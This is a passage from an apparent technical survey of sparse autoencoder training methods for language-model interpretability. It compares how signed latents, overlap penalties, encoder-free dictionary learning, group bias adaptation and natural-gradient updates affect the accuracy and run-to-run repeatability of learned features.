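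They make three changes to a TopK SAE. Latents may take negative values, so that one latent can cover a direction and its opposite. A penalty discourages overlap between latents that are likely to fire together. For a set $S$ of such latents it is

$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j \in S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2,$$

which is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. Finally, the encoder refines its answer in five steps instead of one. The table adds the changes one at a time. Agreement is the average matched cosine, ignoring sign, and shared latents is the overlap between the sets of latents that two runs activate on the same input.

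| SAE | Error, synthetic | Agreement, synthetic | Error, Pythia-160M | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Shared latents, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data the full method almost certainly finds the planted dictionary, because little else could reconstruct noiseless sparse data with so small an error. However, part of the first improvement comes from the test's design, because the planted features are negative half the time and an ordinary TopK SAE would need two latents for each. On Pythia, the SAE with the lowest error was the least repeatable. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is the main remaining obstacle for this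 version. Probing accuracy was 0.906 to 0.909 for all four, so the gains in agreement did not come with better detection of known concepts.

A low overlap penalty $R$ is weak evidence of learning, because random directions already overlap little. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, $R$ is about $79/768$, or 0.10. The TopK SAE trained on Pythia scored 0.183 without the penalty and 0.114 with it, so the penalty brought the overlap closer to its level before training. The identifiability theorem of Nelson and colleagues also requires low reconstruction error, which a random dictionary does not provide.

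*Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder and its starting weights. Its method alternates between finding the best latent values for each input and updating the dictionary with those values fixed. The paper tests this on synthetic data with 3,072 to 12,288 planted features in 768 dimensions. When features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE's average cosine similarity with the planted directions fell from 0.98 with the fewest features to 0.18 with the most, near the chance level of 0.16. The encoder-free method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so accuracy and repeatability rose together here. On real activations, agreement was 17.6% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them.

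Agreement can also rise because a dictionary contains many near-duplicate latents. Without its penalty on similar latents and a step that corrects shrunken latent values, the encoder-free method reached an agreement of 0.84 on CLIP, an image model, but 9,270 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates of others. The full method had one duplicate and an agreement of 0.78. Agreement is therefore worth reporting together with the number of distinct latents.

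### Changing how fast latents learn

Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions along which activations vary little, so training may leave latents there close to their random starting values. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a loss that gives these directions more weight. It reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance.

Group bias adaptation controls how often each latent fires. It is the practical version of an algorithm that Chen and colleagues prove recovers features from random starting weights. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's early firing rate depends heavily on its random encoder vector. Group bias adaptation divides the latents into about ten groups with target rates from, for example, 10% of inputs down to 0.01%. Gradient descent trains all the weights except the encoder offsets. At regular intervals, the algorithm lowers the offset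 of any latent that fires above its target rate and raises the offset of any that almost never fires. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, latents reliably learned a feature when their firing rate was between the feature's frequency and some higher limit. Using many target rates makes it likely that some latents fire at a suitable rate for each feature.

Group bias adaptation recovered all 128 planted features, with a cosine of at least 0.9, on synthetic data where half the inputs contained 3 features and half contained 20. With badly chosen target rates, it recovered only 4%. TopK recovered 98% with $k = 20$ but only 24% with $k = 30$.

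The effect on repeatability was small. In SAEs with 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.37% of latents had a match of more than 0.9 in another run, compared with 0.32% for TopK. That is about 240 latents instead of 210. SAEs with an L1 penalty were usually more consistent than either. (The threshold of 0.9 is much stricter than the usual 0.7.)

Natural-gradient updates address the slow learning of rare latents. Vafaii and colleagues multiply the decoder's gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often latents are active, separately and together. If one latent fires on one token in 460, another fires on one in a million, and their values are held fixed, plain gradient descent removes about 0.2% of the rare latent's error in the time it takes to remove 99% of the common one's. Adam removes roughly 9%. Under the theorem's assumptions, the natural gradient removes 99% of both, so rare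 latents lose the influence of their starting directions as quickly as common ones.

The evidence for this method concerns accuracy. On SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, it recovered feature directions and detected rare features better than every baseline. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, it scored 0.827 on RAVEL, which depends on the decoder, versus 0.748 for a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same number of tokens. The optimizer accounts for only part of these gains, because Vafaii and colleagues also replace the encoder with an iterative search in which overlapping latents suppress one another. In their synthetic experiments, removing that suppression reduced recovery when features overlapped, and versions with ordinary gradients recovered less even when tuned separately.

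However, faster updates cannot make up for missing data. A latent that has fired 25 times gets its direction from only 25 tokens. Two runs trained on different text could therefore differ in their rare features even after their starting weights no longer matter.
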